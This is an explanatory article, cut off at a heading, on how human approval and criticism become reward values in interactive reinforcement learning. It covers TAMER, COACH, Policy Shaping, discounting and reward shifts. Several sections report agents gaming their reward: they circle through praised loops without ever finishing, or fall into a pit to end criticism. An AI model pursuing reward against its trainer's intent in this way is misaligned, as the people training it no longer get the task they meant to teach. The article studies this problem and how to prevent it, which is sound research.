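# Reward values and the correction of mistaken feedback when people train AI agents interactively

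## How does a person's feedback become a number an agent can learn from?

In interactive reinforcement learning, a person (the trainer) watches a software agent or robot act and responds to what it does. The simplest response is evaluative feedback, a signal of how good or bad the behaviour was that doesn't indicate what to do instead. The trainer has to be able to judge the task, but doesn't need to perform it or program a definition of success. Researchers worked out the main methods between about 2005 and 2017, on small games and robots. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) points out that developers who fine-tune language models on human feedback mostly ask people which of two outputs they prefer. Approval or disapproval of single actions poses a different problem, because someone has to decide what number each signal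 stands for.

An early example is the video game Sophie's Kitchen. In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006) asked 18 people to teach a simulated robot, Sophie, to bake a cake, and all but one succeeded. Trainers dragged the mouse up to approve or down to disapprove, which sent Sophie a number between -1 and 1. To simplify the arithmetic, suppose instead that the trainer has two buttons, "good" worth +1 and "bad" worth -1. Sophie stands at the shelf holding the eggs, with a bowl of flour in front of her. She tips the eggs into the bowl, and the trainer presses "good".

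The state, s, is the whole situation at that moment: where Sophie and each object are, and what the bowl contains. The kitchen has about 10,000 states. Tipping in the eggs is an action, a, and Sophie has between two and seven actions available in any state. Her policy is the rule she uses to pick actions, usually a probability for each action in each state. A reward, r, is a number the agent receives after an action, and a standard reinforcement learning agent tries to collect as much reward as it can over time.

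The discount factor, γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much future rewards count. Thomaz and colleagues set it at 0.75, so a reward one step away counts for three quarters of its size and a reward three steps away for about 42%. The action value Q(s,a) is the expected total discounted reward if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. Adding the eggs can have a high action value even if nobody praises it, as long as it leads to a cake that earns a reward.

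Sophie received rewards from two sources. A programmed function supplied environment reward. *Socially Guided Machine Learning* (Thomaz and Breazeal, 2005) describes a version in which this reward was -0.04 in every state short of the goal and -1 for a disaster such as putting the eggs in the oven. The trainer's signals supplied human reward, the number that the system assigns to a piece of evaluative feedback.

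### From the button to the action

A button press is initially just an event with a timestamp. Metz and colleagues call this event a measurement and describe how it is translated into a feedback value and a target, which is the stretch of behaviour the value applies to. With buttons or a slider, the system can read the value directly from the device. With a spoken comment, it needs an extra component, such as a classifier that turns the words into -1, 0 or +1.

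A value scheme is the rule that assigns a number to every possible signal, including silence. Sophie's two imaginary buttons follow a symmetric scheme, in which praise and criticism have equal size and opposite sign. The designer chooses how much each press is worth, in this case 1, and what happens when the trainer presses several times in quick succession. In Sophie's Kitchen, the agent received only the latest signal in each cycle. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, used reward aggregation, which adds the signals together, so three quick presses of a +1 button make +3.

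The system then has to decide which recent actions a signal refers to, which is called the credit assignment problem. By the time the trainer gives feedback, Sophie may already have reached for the spoon. MacGlashan and colleagues, who take the figure from earlier work by Bradley Knox, put the human delay at about 0.2 to 0.8 seconds. That hardly matters for an agent that acts every few seconds. But a robot that makes a decision every 33 milliseconds makes between 6 and 24 decisions in that time, and the trainer may have meant any one of them or the whole run.

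One solution to the delay is to divide credit among recent actions according to the probability that the trainer was reacting to each one. Knox and Stone (2009) did this in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, using an assumed distribution of reaction times in which none was faster than 0.2 seconds. They tested the method on Mountain Car, a simulation in which a car has to rock back and forth between two hills to gain enough momentum to climb out. The car acted about every 0.15 seconds, and they assumed that all delays between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds were equally likely. If a press arrives just as a step ends, that step's action gets no credit, the action before it gets 25%, and the two before that get 37.5% each.

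A designer can also use a fixed delay, or make the agent pause after every step to give the trainer time to respond. *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (Arzate Cruz and Igarashi, 2021) found all of these approaches in use. Pausing removes most of the ambiguity, but the agent can learn only as fast as the person can react. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) lists this slowness as one reason direct human reward is often impractical.

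Experiments in *DQN-TAMER* (2018) showed that human feedback could harm existing learning algorithms if the agent ignored the delay and took each signal as a comment on the present moment. It is less clear how accurate the model of the delay has to be. The method proposed in *DQN-TAMER* still worked when the real delays followed a different distribution from the assumed one, but Arzate Cruz and Igarashi cite an experiment with another algorithm, Deep TAMER, in which a small change in the assumed timing had a large effect on performance. Because the algorithms and tasks differed, neither result is a reliable guide to how a new system will behave. All these methods also assume that a signal refers to past behaviour, but Sophie's trainers sometimes used signals to hint at what she should do next.

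### One press, four learners

Once the agent has a value and a target, it can update itself. Four families of algorithms do this differently, and the same +1 for tipping in the eggs has a different meaning in each.

**Q-learning.** Thomaz and colleagues fed human reward into a standard algorithm that keeps a table of estimated action values and corrects one entry after each step:

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a) ]

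The arrow means "becomes". The step size α, 0.3 in Sophie's Kitchen, is the share of the error that the agent corrects in each update. The reward r combines the human and environment rewards, s′ is the state that follows, and max Q(s′,a′) is the highest value in the table for any action a′ available in that state. The bracket compares the old estimate with the reward just received plus the discounted value of what the agent can expect next.

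If every entry starts at 0 and we ignore the small environment reward, the press raises the value of tipping in the eggs to 0.3 × 1 = 0.3. This value then spreads to other actions. The next time Sophie picks up the eggs, she reaches a state with an action worth 0.3, so the value of picking them up rises by 0.3 × 0.75 × 0.3, or about 0.07, even though nobody praised that action.

This learner treats +1 as an amount of reward to collect. That suits a trainer who gives points the way a programmed reward function would. But if the agent finds a loop of praised actions, it may collect more reward by repeating the loop than by finishing the cake. This is one reason why adding a constant to every signal can change what the agent learns.

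**TAMER.** The name stands for Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement. Knox and Stone (2008), in *TAMER*, argued that a trainer who praises an action has already thought about where it leads, so the agent has no need to add up future reward as well. It should learn to predict the trainer's signal and take whichever action has the highest prediction. In a table with one entry for each state and action, the rule is:

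H(s,a) ← H(s,a) + α [ h − H(s,a) ]

H(s,a) is the predicted signal and h is the one the trainer gave. Knox and Stone used a weighted sum of features of the state and action to make the prediction, so feedback in one situation also changes the predictions for similar ones. The table is the special case in which each state-action pair has its own feature. When they spread credit over several actions, they compared h with the credit-weighted sum of the predictions for those actions and corrected each prediction in proportion to its share of the credit.

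TAMER's formula is the Q-learning update with γ set to 0 and all the reward coming from the trainer. *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (2021) accordingly describes TAMER as a form of short-sighted, or "myopic", reinforcement learning. When the trainer gives no feedback, a Q-learning agent treats the human reward as 0 and updates its table, whereas a TAMER agent makes no update because the trainer may have looked away or may be satisfied.

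With the same step size, the press takes H from 0 to 0.3, as in Q-learning, but picking up the eggs gains nothing unless the delay model gives it part of the credit. Because the agent now treats +1 as a measurement to match, praise can lower an estimate. Suppose a burst of quick presses had earlier pushed H up to 3. A single +1 then lowers it to 3 + 0.3 × (1 − 3) = 2.4, and if another action's estimate is 2.5, Sophie will switch to that action right after being praised. MacGlashan and colleagues produced this kind of unlearning on a real robot.

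**COACH.** Their own algorithm, Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans, does without a table of predicted rewards. It adjusts the policy directly:

θ ← θ + α f e

The symbol θ stands for the numbers that determine the policy, and f is the trainer's feedback. The last factor, e, is an eligibility trace, a fading record of recent actions through which one signal can affect several of them. At each step, before any feedback is applied, the agent refreshes the trace:

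e ← λ e + ∇π(s,a) / π(s,a)

Here π(s,a) is the probability the policy gives the action, and ∇π(s,a) is the direction to move θ to make that action more likely. Dividing by π(s,a) gives rare actions a larger update, which compensates for how seldom they occur. The number λ, between 0 and 1, sets how slowly the trace fades. At 0.95, an action one step back gets 95% of its original weight, and an action about 14 steps back gets half. To allow for reaction time, the state and action added to the trace are from a fixed number of steps earlier.

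Suppose Sophie has three equally likely actions. Each has its own preference number in θ, and the actions' probabilities are proportional to the exponentials of those numbers. If she tips in the eggs and receives +1, with α at 0.3 and an empty trace, the preference for that action rises by 0.2 and the other two fall by 0.1 each. The action's probability rises from 33% to 40%. Pressing "bad" instead would have lowered it to 27%. Unlike in TAMER, any positive signal strengthens the action it is applied to, however small the signal is compared with earlier ones.

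COACH treats a trainer's feedback as the advantage of an action, A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s), where V(s) is the average action value in that state, weighted by how often the policy takes each action. Feedback of +1 therefore means that the action was better than what the agent usually does. Suppose three actions have values of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9. While the agent nearly always takes the worst one, the middle action has an advantage of about +0.3 and deserves praise. Once the agent nearly always takes the best one, the middle action has an advantage of about −0.4 and deserves criticism. An action the agent has fully adopted has an advantage of 0, so the trainer can stop giving feedback on it without undoing what the agent has learned.

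MacGlashan and colleagues supported this interpretation with an online experiment in which people judged the same step differently depending on how the learner had behaved before. They also proved that the algorithm converges to a local optimum, a policy that no small change improves, if the feedback matches the advantage on average. Whether real trainers' feedback comes close enough to this condition has to be tested by experiment, since trainers can only estimate the agent's policy by watching it.

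**Policy Shaping.** Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, in *Policy Shaping* (2013), gave up the idea that praise has a size. Their algorithm, Advise, counts labels. If D is the number of "right" labels an action has received in a given state minus the number of "wrong" ones, then the probability that the action is right is:

C^D / ( C^D + (1 − C)^D )

C is the assumed share of labels that are correct. The formula follows from Bayes' rule, which revises a probability in light of evidence. Suppose an action has m "right" labels and n "wrong" ones. That record has probability C^m (1 − C)^n if the action is right, and (1 − C)^m C^n if it is wrong. If the odds start even, the probability that the action is right is C^m (1 − C)^n divided by the sum of both expressions. The common factors cancel, so for a given C the probability depends only on the difference D = m − n.

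With C at 0.8, one press of "good" gives an 80% probability that the action is right. With C at 0.55, one press gives 55%, and it takes ten more "good" labels than "bad" ones to reach 88%. At 0.5, the probability stays at 50% however many labels arrive. Griffith and colleagues also assumed that only one action is right in each state, so praise for one counts against the rest. If Sophie has three actions and a single "right" label, with C at 0.8, tipping in the eggs gets a probability of two thirds and the others get a sixth each. The agent multiplies these probabilities by those from environment reward and acts on the product. Griffith and colleagues left credit assignment for later work, and they tested the method with a simulated trainer whose error rate they could set.

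The table shows the effect of the press on all four learners, and then of a second press after Sophie has repeated the action in the same state. It uses the starting points above, a C of 0.8 and, for COACH, a trace that is empty before each praised action.

| Learner | What +1 stands for | After one press | After two | Effect on picking up the eggs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Reward to collect | Action value 0.30 | 0.51 | Rises when Sophie next does it |
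| TAMER | A signal to predict | Predicted signal 0.30 | 0.51 | None, unless the delay model gives it credit |
| COACH | Better than the agent's usual behaviour | Probability of acting this way 40% | 47% | A slightly weaker push, if it is still in the trace |
| Policy Shaping | One vote that the action is right | Probability of being right 80% | 94% | None |

If a press counts as +10 instead of +1, the Q-learning and TAMER entries become 3 after the first press, and COACH takes a step ten times as large. The Policy Shaping row does not change.

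### What the designer still has to decide

After choosing a learner, the designer still has three decisions to make. The first is what numbers to assign to praise, criticism and silence, and how heavily to weigh human reward against environment reward. The second is how the trainer gives feedback, which might be through two buttons, a slider, repeated presses or speech. The third is how to handle the trainer's mistakes. These decisions constrain each other. A learner that only counts labels can't use the extra detail a slider provides, and if the system adds up quick presses, an accidental extra press makes the praise larger without changing its sign.

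People use "undo" for three different operations. Suppose the trainer meant to praise Sophie for the eggs but hit "bad" by mistake. Retraction removes the mistaken signal from the record, so the agent learns as if the trainer had never given it. Compensation leaves the signal in the record and offsets it with feedback of the opposite sign. In action reversal, the agent undoes its own last action in the world, which leaves the trainer's feedback unchanged.

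Thomaz and Breazeal added action reversal, which they called UNDO, to a later version of Sophie. In ordinary Q-learning, a reward affects the choice of action only when the agent returns to the same state. This can take a long time, so a trainer who has just pressed "bad" sees no reaction. The modified Sophie responded to criticism immediately by reversing her last action if it had an opposite, such as putting down an object she had picked up or turning back the way she had come. She still recorded the criticism as a negative reward, so if a trainer pressed "bad" by accident after a correct action, she would reverse the action and also learn from the mistaken reward.

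## What happens when the values are shifted or scaled?

By convention, praise is worth +1, silence 0 and criticism −1. A designer could multiply these values by 10, or add 1 to each so that praise is worth 2, silence 1 and criticism 0. Both changes keep the three signals in the same order. Multiplying by a positive number doesn't change the best policy, but adding a constant can change it completely, depending on whether the task ends and how much weight the agent gives later reward.

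### Multiplying every value

If the designer multiplies every reward by a positive number k, each action value is also multiplied by k, so the best action in each state stays the same. *Signal Temporal Logic-Guided Apprenticeship Learning* (2023) gives a similar short proof. k must be positive because a negative number would turn praise into criticism.

How the agent reaches that policy can still change, most of all with COACH, where a larger value means a larger step. In the earlier example, a press worth +1 raised the probability of tipping in the eggs from 33% to 40%. A press worth +10 would raise it to 91%, and an accidental press worth −10 would cut it to 2%. Q-learning and TAMER are less sensitive. If all their estimates start at 0 and the agent always takes the action with the highest estimate, scaling changes only the size of the estimates.

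The scale also matters when the agent has another source of reward. Sophie lost 1 point of environment reward for putting the eggs in the oven. If her trainer had praised this by mistake, a press worth +1 would have cancelled the penalty, a press worth +10 would have turned it into a gain of 9, and a press worth +0.1 would have barely reduced it. Scaling is therefore harmless only if it applies to all the agent's rewards.

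### Adding a constant

Suppose the designer adds c to the reward on every step and an episode, one run of the task from start to end, lasts T steps. With a discount factor of γ, the agent's total grows by

S = c + cγ + cγ² + … + cγ^(T−1)

Multiplying by γ and subtracting the result from S cancels everything except the first and last terms, so S − γS = c − cγ^T and

S = c(1 − γ^T) / (1 − γ)

When γ is 1, the sum is cT. The agent's behaviour affects the sum only through T. In a task that never ends, γ^T shrinks to 0 and the sum becomes c/(1 − γ) whatever the agent does, so the best policy stays the same. In a task with an end, a positive c rewards long episodes and a negative c rewards short ones. The table shows how much the agent gains when c is 1.

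| Discount factor | Episode of 5 steps | Episode of 19 steps | No end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 2.8 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.99 | 4.9 | 17.4 | 100 |
| 1 | 5 | 19 | Unlimited |

If a positive constant is added to the reward at every step and the discount factor is 0.7, prolonging an episode past the first few steps adds little to the agent's return. With a discount factor of 0.99, an agent that never finishes gains about 20 times as much from the constant as one that finishes in five steps.

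When a constant is added to every reward, the value of a state that ends the task stays at 0, because no reward follows it. This is easy to overlook. *Signal Temporal Logic-Guided Apprenticeship Learning* includes a proof that adding a constant never changes the best policy, but the proof assumes that the value of every next state rises. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, found a similar omission in *Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping* (2022).

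Müller and Kudenko's argument also implies that the shift can be made harmless by changing the amount added on the last step. Potential-based reward shaping gives each state s a potential Φ(s) and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. This never changes the best policy as long as the potential is 0 wherever an episode ends. If every other state has the potential c/(γ − 1), the added reward is c on an ordinary step and c/(1 − γ) on the last. A designer who adds 1 to every reward at a discount factor of 0.99 would therefore have to add 100 on the last step, instead of 1, to keep the best policy the same. The discounted return of every episode would then rise by 100, however long the episode lasted.

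A true shift adds the same constant to silence as to praise and criticism. If the designer adds 1 to praise and criticism but leaves silence at 0, a Q-learning agent can no longer distinguish criticism from silence, because both are worth 0. Adding a constant doesn't affect TAMER's choice between actions that have had enough feedback, because TAMER ignores silence and later reward. It has no effect on Policy Shaping.

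### Why a praised agent may never finish

Trainers tend to give more praise than criticism, so human reward often behaves as if a positive constant had been added to it. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone (2012) examined how positive trainers had been in earlier experiments. In Sophie's Kitchen, 16 of 18 trainers gave more positive than negative signals in the first quarter of the session, when the agent usually performed worst. Of 46 people who had trained TAMER agents on Tetris or Mountain Car, 45 gave more positive than negative reward in total and one gave equal amounts. Even the trainers of the eight Tetris agents that couldn't clear ten lines a game gave more praise than criticism.

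Knox and Stone called the result the "positive circuits" problem. A circuit is a sequence of actions that brings the agent back to where it began, such as walking round a block. If the rewards along a circuit add up to more than 0, the agent can keep collecting them by repeating it, whereas reaching the goal ends the episode and the agent receives no more reward. Earlier researchers had described such loops in agents with programmed rewards, and Knox and Stone connected them to human trainers.

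Suppose a robot can reach its goal in five steps and the trainer praises each one, for +1 a step. The robot can also walk round a five-step loop, where the trainer praises three steps and criticises two, for an average of +0.2 a step. If we treat the loop's reward as a constant +0.2 a step, the value of the loop is 0.2/(1 − γ) and the value of the path is (1 − γ⁵)/(1 − γ).

| Discount factor | Circling forever | Walking to the goal | Better choice |
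|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 20 | 4.9 | Circling |
| 0.7 | 0.67 | 2.8 | The goal |

The two are equal when γ⁵ = 0.8, so when the discount factor γ is about 0.956. At higher discount factors, the agent does better by circling, even though the trainer has praised every step towards the goal and criticised two fifths of the loop.

The trainer could try to compensate with a large reward at the goal. With a discount factor of 0.99, the last step would need about 16 points on top of its +1, or about 17 presses in quick succession if the system adds them up. With a discount factor of 1, no finite reward is enough. One more criticism per loop would also work, lowering the average reward to −0.2, but the trainer would have to do this for every loop the agent could find. Knox and Stone doubted that people would naturally give feedback this way.

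A mostly negative trainer creates the opposite problem. Suppose there is a pit two steps away, and falling into it ends the episode. The trainer gives −1 for each step towards the pit and −0.5 for each of the five steps towards the goal. At a discount factor of 0.99, the discounted rewards total −1.99 for the pit and −2.45 for the goal, so the agent does better by jumping in. At 0.7, the totals are −1.7 and −1.39, so the agent heads for the goal. Designers often use a small negative reward to make an agent hurry, as in Sophie's −0.04 per step, but this only works well if the quickest ending is also a good one.

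Researchers had mostly avoided positive circuits without identifying them. Programmed tasks rarely use a discount factor below 0.9, but Knox and Stone found values of 0.7, 0.75 and 0.9 in earlier work with human reward, and 0 for TAMER. One project had used 0.99, but its agent acted every 5 milliseconds, so a reward one second away counted for only 13% of its size. With the same discount factor and steps of 0.8 seconds, a reward about 55 seconds away would still count for half its size.

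### Tests with human trainers

Knox and Stone first tested the idea on Mountain Car, using records from 19 people who had trained TAMER agents. They built a model of each trainer's reward and ran a standard reinforcement learning algorithm on it at discount factors from 0 to 1, for 4,000 episodes of at most 400 steps each. At a discount factor of 1, none of the 19 resulting agents ever reached the top of the hill within the limit, which is the worst possible result. At 0.99, 18 of the 19 failed in the same way. Yet all 19 agents collected more predicted human reward per episode at a discount factor of 1 than at 0. The five agents that Knox and Stone watched were all moving in circuits.

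The people in those records had trained an agent that learned to maximize only immediate reward, and they might have behaved differently with one that also took future reward into account. Knox and Stone therefore ran a second experiment in which each person trained an agent that used the discount factor being tested. They recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to teach a simulated robot frog to find water in a maze of 30 squares. The shortest route took 19 steps, and each step lasted about 0.8 seconds. Trainers pressed one key to give a reward of +1 and another to give −1. Training stopped when the frog had reached the water five times or taken 300 steps.

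The agent used an algorithm that Knox and Stone later named VI-TAMER. It predicts the trainer's signals as TAMER does, then uses value iteration, a planning method that repeatedly recalculates the value of every state, to find the actions that collect the most predicted reward. There were only 30 squares, so the agent could recalculate all their values about 40 times per step. It therefore nearly always took the best action according to its current predictions, and a failure to reach the water was probably due to the objective rather than poor planning.

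Success fell as the discount factor rose. Judging from the paper's group sizes and significance tests, all 10 agents reached the water five times at a discount factor of 0, as did 7 of 8 at 0.7, 5 of 10 at 0.9 and 1 of 7 at 1. The drops from 0 to 0.9 (p = 0.0325) and from 0 to 1 (p = 0.0006) were statistically significant, but the drop from 0 to 0.7 was not. The groups were small, but the decline matches the Mountain Car result.

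The balance of praise and criticism supports the explanation. Within each group, the agents that never reached the water received a higher ratio of positive to negative reward than any agent that did. Every trainer in the group with a discount factor of 0 gave more positive than negative reward, but most trainers at 0.99 and 1 gave more negative. This was partly because trainers adapted to how their agents responded. One trainer at 0.9 reported that the agent responded little to praise and wrote that "Only [the punishment] key stroke worked."

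Adapting often wasn't enough to prevent loops with a positive total reward. Knox and Stone searched the 42 finished reward models and found at least one such loop in 35 of them (83%). Even among trainers who gave mostly negative reward, half had created one. A later paper by Knox and Stone gives the share of trainers with these loops as 66.7%, but in the original paper that figure is the share who gave more positive than negative reward.

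### Making the goal a new beginning

If the agent loses future reward by reaching the goal, the designer can let the reward continue. In *Learning Non-Myopically from Human-Generated Reward*, Knox and Stone (2013) repeated the maze experiment with a task that never ended from the agent's perspective. When the frog reached the water, it moved straight back to the start, and the agent treated this as an ordinary step.

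In the worked example, the robot can now walk the five-step path over and over for +1 a step. At a discount factor of 0.99, this is worth 100, while the loop is worth 20. At 0.7, the values are 3.3 and 0.67. Adding a constant to every reward raises the value of both options by the same amount, so a generally positive trainer no longer makes the goal unattractive.

The new experiment had between 20 and 23 usable trainers at each discount factor. At 0.99, 19 of 23 agents reached the water five times within 300 steps, compared with 14 of 20 at 0.9 and 12 of 23 at 1. Below 1, success no longer depended noticeably on the discount factor. A discount factor of 1 suits an endless task poorly because every policy with a positive average reward then has an infinite total. Knox and Stone described the result at 0.99 as the first successful case of an agent learning from live human reward while giving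 substantial weight to the distant future.

The two maze experiments used different people at different times, so comparing them is less reliable than comparing groups within one experiment. At a discount factor of 0, the agent ignores the future, so both versions of the task are equivalent for it. The later trainers did slightly but not significantly worse at that setting. Better trainers are therefore unlikely to explain the improvement at high discount factors.

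Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, combined these studies with further analysis and considered two other remedies. One was to make every reward negative, which would remove positive circuits, but the designer would have to know in advance that every possible ending was a success. The other was to give the agent a positive reward after it finished. Returning the agent to the start has the same effect as giving it a final reward equal to what it can expect to receive by starting again.

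Another test used a maze with a pit closer to the start than the water, and a discount factor of 0.99. Criticising everything doesn't work in this maze, because the agent can stop the criticism fastest by falling into the pit. With VI-TAMER, agents in the endless version were far more likely to reach the water ten times than agents in the version with an end (p < 0.0001).

### What strong discounting costs

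A discount factor of 0 avoids positive circuits in either kind of task, but the agent then depends on the trainer to judge every choice. It can learn that turning left at a corner earns praise, but it can't work out that a different turn would also lead to the water. The trainer has to teach the route, and a change in the maze can make that route useless.

Knox and Stone tested this on the agents that had learned the endless task successfully. They first started each one from ten different squares away from the best route. Of the 19 agents trained with a discount factor of 0.99, 18 found the water within 100 steps from all ten squares, and agents trained with lower discount factors generally did worse. Some of the difference may be because some agents had visited these squares more often than others during training.

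Knox and Stone then blocked the best route two squares before the water. Nine of the 19 agents trained with a discount factor of 0.99 found another way, compared with one of 14 at 0.9 and none at 0.7 or 0. Looking further ahead clearly helped, although about half the agents trained at 0.99 still failed. A trainer can use rewards to mark a goal or each correct step, and an agent that has learned only about correct steps has no information about the alternatives, whatever its discount factor.

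Short-sighted learning also fails if the feedback doesn't already take the future into account. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) compared TAMER, Q-learning and E-COACH, a version of COACH, in a simulated 10-by-10 grid. The feedback was either plain reward for each step, a judgement of whether the action was right, or the action's advantage over the agent's usual behaviour. Q-learning and E-COACH learned well from all three kinds. TAMER did poorly with plain reward, which is 0 on most steps if the only reward is at the goal. It also had difficulty with advantage, although MacGlashan and colleagues had found that it could do well with that kind of feedback. *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* links TAMER's short-sightedness to its failures in more complex environments.

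### When a harmless constant still gets in the way

The case for endless tasks with a high discount factor assumes that the agent can find the best policy for its rewards. VI-TAMER could do this because the maze was tiny. In a larger task, an agent has to concentrate on states it has visited or could soon reach, and adding a positive constant to the rewards can then cause problems even if the task never ends.

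The reason is the agent's starting estimates. Müller and Kudenko show that when all Q-learning estimates start at the same value, Q₀, the first reward r for an action raises its estimate only if r is greater than (1 − γ)Q₀. If the estimates start at 0, any positive reward makes an action look better than untried ones, so the agent tends to repeat it, while any negative reward leads the agent to try something else. *Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping* describes this as a trade-off in which a positive shift favours what the agent already knows and a negative shift favours exploration.

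In an endless task with discount factor γ, adding a constant c to every reward raises all the true values by c/(1 − γ). If c is 1 and γ is 0.99, estimates that start at 0 are 100 lower relative to the true values than they would be without the shift. The agent has to make up this difference for every action before it can compare the actions fairly.

Knox and Stone found signs of this problem with human trainers. They changed VI-TAMER so that it planned by simulating sequences of up to 40 steps from the frog's current position, which gave nearby squares far more updates than distant ones. In the endless maze at a discount factor of 0.99, the median agent took 250 steps to first reach the water, compared with 70 for the original algorithm. In maps of the learned values, distant squares had often received no updates and were still at 0. Positive reward had made familiar squares look better than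 unfamiliar ones, so the agent stayed near them and its trainer had no chance to give feedback on the rest of the maze.

With this weaker planner, the endless version of the task had no clear advantage over the version with an end. In the pit experiment, the weaker planner was more successful than the original in the version with an end (p = 0.0365), probably because it was worse at finding positive circuits and so pursued the wrong objective less effectively.

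Mountain Car gave a more encouraging but still mixed result. Knox and Stone reran the 19 reward models with the car returning to its start after each success. At a discount factor of 0.99, the car took an average of 153 fewer steps per episode than in the original task. But performance was best at 0.7 and fell as the discount factor rose further. They advised using strong discounting in applications and treating far-sighted learning in endless tasks as a research goal. Their results already support a high discount factor for small problems that an agent can plan through completely.

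To remove the constant, *Reward Centering* (2024) proposes that the agent keep a running estimate of its average reward and subtract it from each new reward. In endless tasks, shifting all the rewards made standard methods perform much worse and had no effect on methods with centring. *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (2025) tested a version of the technique with several algorithms on simulated robots. The average improvement in reward per step ranged from about 9% to 158%.

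Those tests used programmed rewards. The average of a human trainer's rewards can drift during a session, and the estimate would have to track it. Subtracting an average also shifts every reward, so centring is unsuitable for a task with an end unless the designer corrects the last step. If the trainer's rewards are mostly positive, centring would lower them all and so favour shorter episodes, including those that end in a pit.

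### The same constant in learning from comparisons

The problem also appears when people compare two pieces of behaviour instead of scoring single actions. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, point out that such comparisons don't determine the constant c added to every reward. If both pieces are three steps long, the constant adds 3c to each total and the difference between them stays the same, so the learning algorithm can fit the data equally well with any value of c. When an agent later uses those rewards in a task that can end, the arbitrary value of c can determine whether it tries to finish.

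Knox and colleagues tested this in 90 small grid worlds with simulated preferences, over 1,080 runs. They assumed that people prefer the behaviour that departs least from the best possible choices, so the algorithm was learning each action's advantage over the best available one. They compared an agent that took the highest-scoring action with one that treated the scores as rewards and added them up. The two agents performed differently in 75 runs, and in 73 of these the researchers had correctly predicted which would do better, based on the best loop available. If that loop had a positive total, the agent that added up scores avoided finishing, and if the total was negative, it tried to finish. This helped or hurt depending on whether finishing was right.

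Their remedy was to include comparisons in which behaviour continues past the end of the task, with a reward of 0 for each extra step. These steps give a fixed value to compare with, so the constant is no longer arbitrary. This brought the best score in each state closer to 0 but not all the way, and the agents often still had some bias towards or against finishing.

Zero matters here because, as Knox and colleagues prove, the discount factor doesn't affect the best policy if the best action in every state has a reward of exactly 0 and all the others have negative rewards. The highest total the agent can achieve from any state is then 0, which it gets by always taking the best action. They use this result to explain a puzzle in how developers fine-tuned language models such as ChatGPT and Llama 2. The developers treated each reply as a separate decision, which amounts to a discount factor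 of 0, even though a conversation can have many turns. If the learned scores are really advantages, ignoring later turns does no harm.

A trainer with buttons could do the equivalent by giving 0 for the best action and criticising everything else. Any loop that keeps the agent from its goal contains at least one wrong step, so it would have a negative total, as would any route into the pit. But the trainer would have to catch those wrong steps, because a loop that went uncriticised would be worth 0, the same as walking to the goal.

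## How much should one kind of feedback count against another?

Scaling and shifting apply the same change to every signal's value. A designer can also change just one value, for example by making praise worth +4 while criticism stays at −1 and silence at 0. If the trainer always responded, this would be equivalent to scaling and shifting, because multiplying +1 and −1 by 2.5 and then adding 1.5 gives +4 and −1. But the same calculation would raise silence from 0 to 1.5. Leaving silence at 0 puts praise 4 points above silence and criticism only 1 point below it.

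The same question of relative size comes up when a trainer can give both strong and weak praise, and when the agent also receives reward from another source.

### Praise against criticism

Suppose an agent can either act or do nothing, and doing nothing earns 0. The trainer approves of the action with probability p. Approval is worth a and disapproval −b, so the action earns on average

pa − (1 − p)b

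This is positive when p(a + b) is greater than b, so the action pays when

p > b / (a + b)

| Approval | Disapproval | Break-even chance of approval | Average reward if the chance is 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | −1 | 50% | +0.2 |
| +4 | −1 | 20% | +2.0 |
| +1 | −4 | 80% | −1.0 |

Suppose an action has a 60% chance of approval, and approval is worth +1. An agent that considers only immediate reward will act if disapproval is worth −1, but do nothing if it is worth −4.

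The ratio of praise to criticism does not affect the choice between two actions if the trainer responds to both every time, with either praise or criticism. If praise is worth +a, criticism is worth −b and p is the probability of praise, the average reward is p(a + b) − b. This rises with p, so the agent prefers the action more likely to be praised, whatever the positive values of a and b. The ratio can matter when the trainer is sometimes silent. Suppose the trainer praises action X 60% of the time and criticises it 40% of the time, but praises action Y 20% of the time and otherwise gives no response. For a learner that counts silence as 0, X and Y both earn 0.2 on average at +1 and −1. At +4 and −1, X earns 2.0 and Y earns 0.8. At +1 and −4, X loses 1.0 and Y earns 0.2. TAMER skips silence, so it would rate Y at the full value of praise and prefer it in all three cases.

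It isn't obvious that silence should count as 0. Loftin, Peng and colleagues point out in *Learning Something from Nothing* that 0 is better than −1, so it suggests that the agent should keep doing what it did, but it is also worse than +1, so it suggests that the agent should try something else.

An unequal ratio also makes training less tolerant of wrong button presses. If the trainer presses the wrong button a fraction e of the time, a right action receives praise with probability 1 − e and a wrong one with probability e. At +1 and −4, a right action has a positive average reward only if e is below 20%, so a trainer who is wrong a quarter of the time teaches the agent to do nothing. At +4 and −1, a wrong action has a positive average reward once e is above 20%, so the same trainer makes wrong actions more rewarding than doing nothing. At +1 and −1, neither problem appears until the trainer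 is wrong more than half the time.

The break-even formula also applies to the loops that trap far-sighted agents, if p stands for the share of steps that the trainer praises. In the earlier example, the trainer praised three of the loop's five steps and criticised two, for an average of +0.2 a step. Raising praise to +4 raises that average to +2, and even a loop with only two praised steps in five then averages +1. If praise stays at +1 and criticism is worth −4, the original loop averages −1 a step and the agent no longer gains by repeating it. But heavier criticism also makes the agent more likely to prefer any quick ending, including a pit.

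### Choosing the ratio from a target

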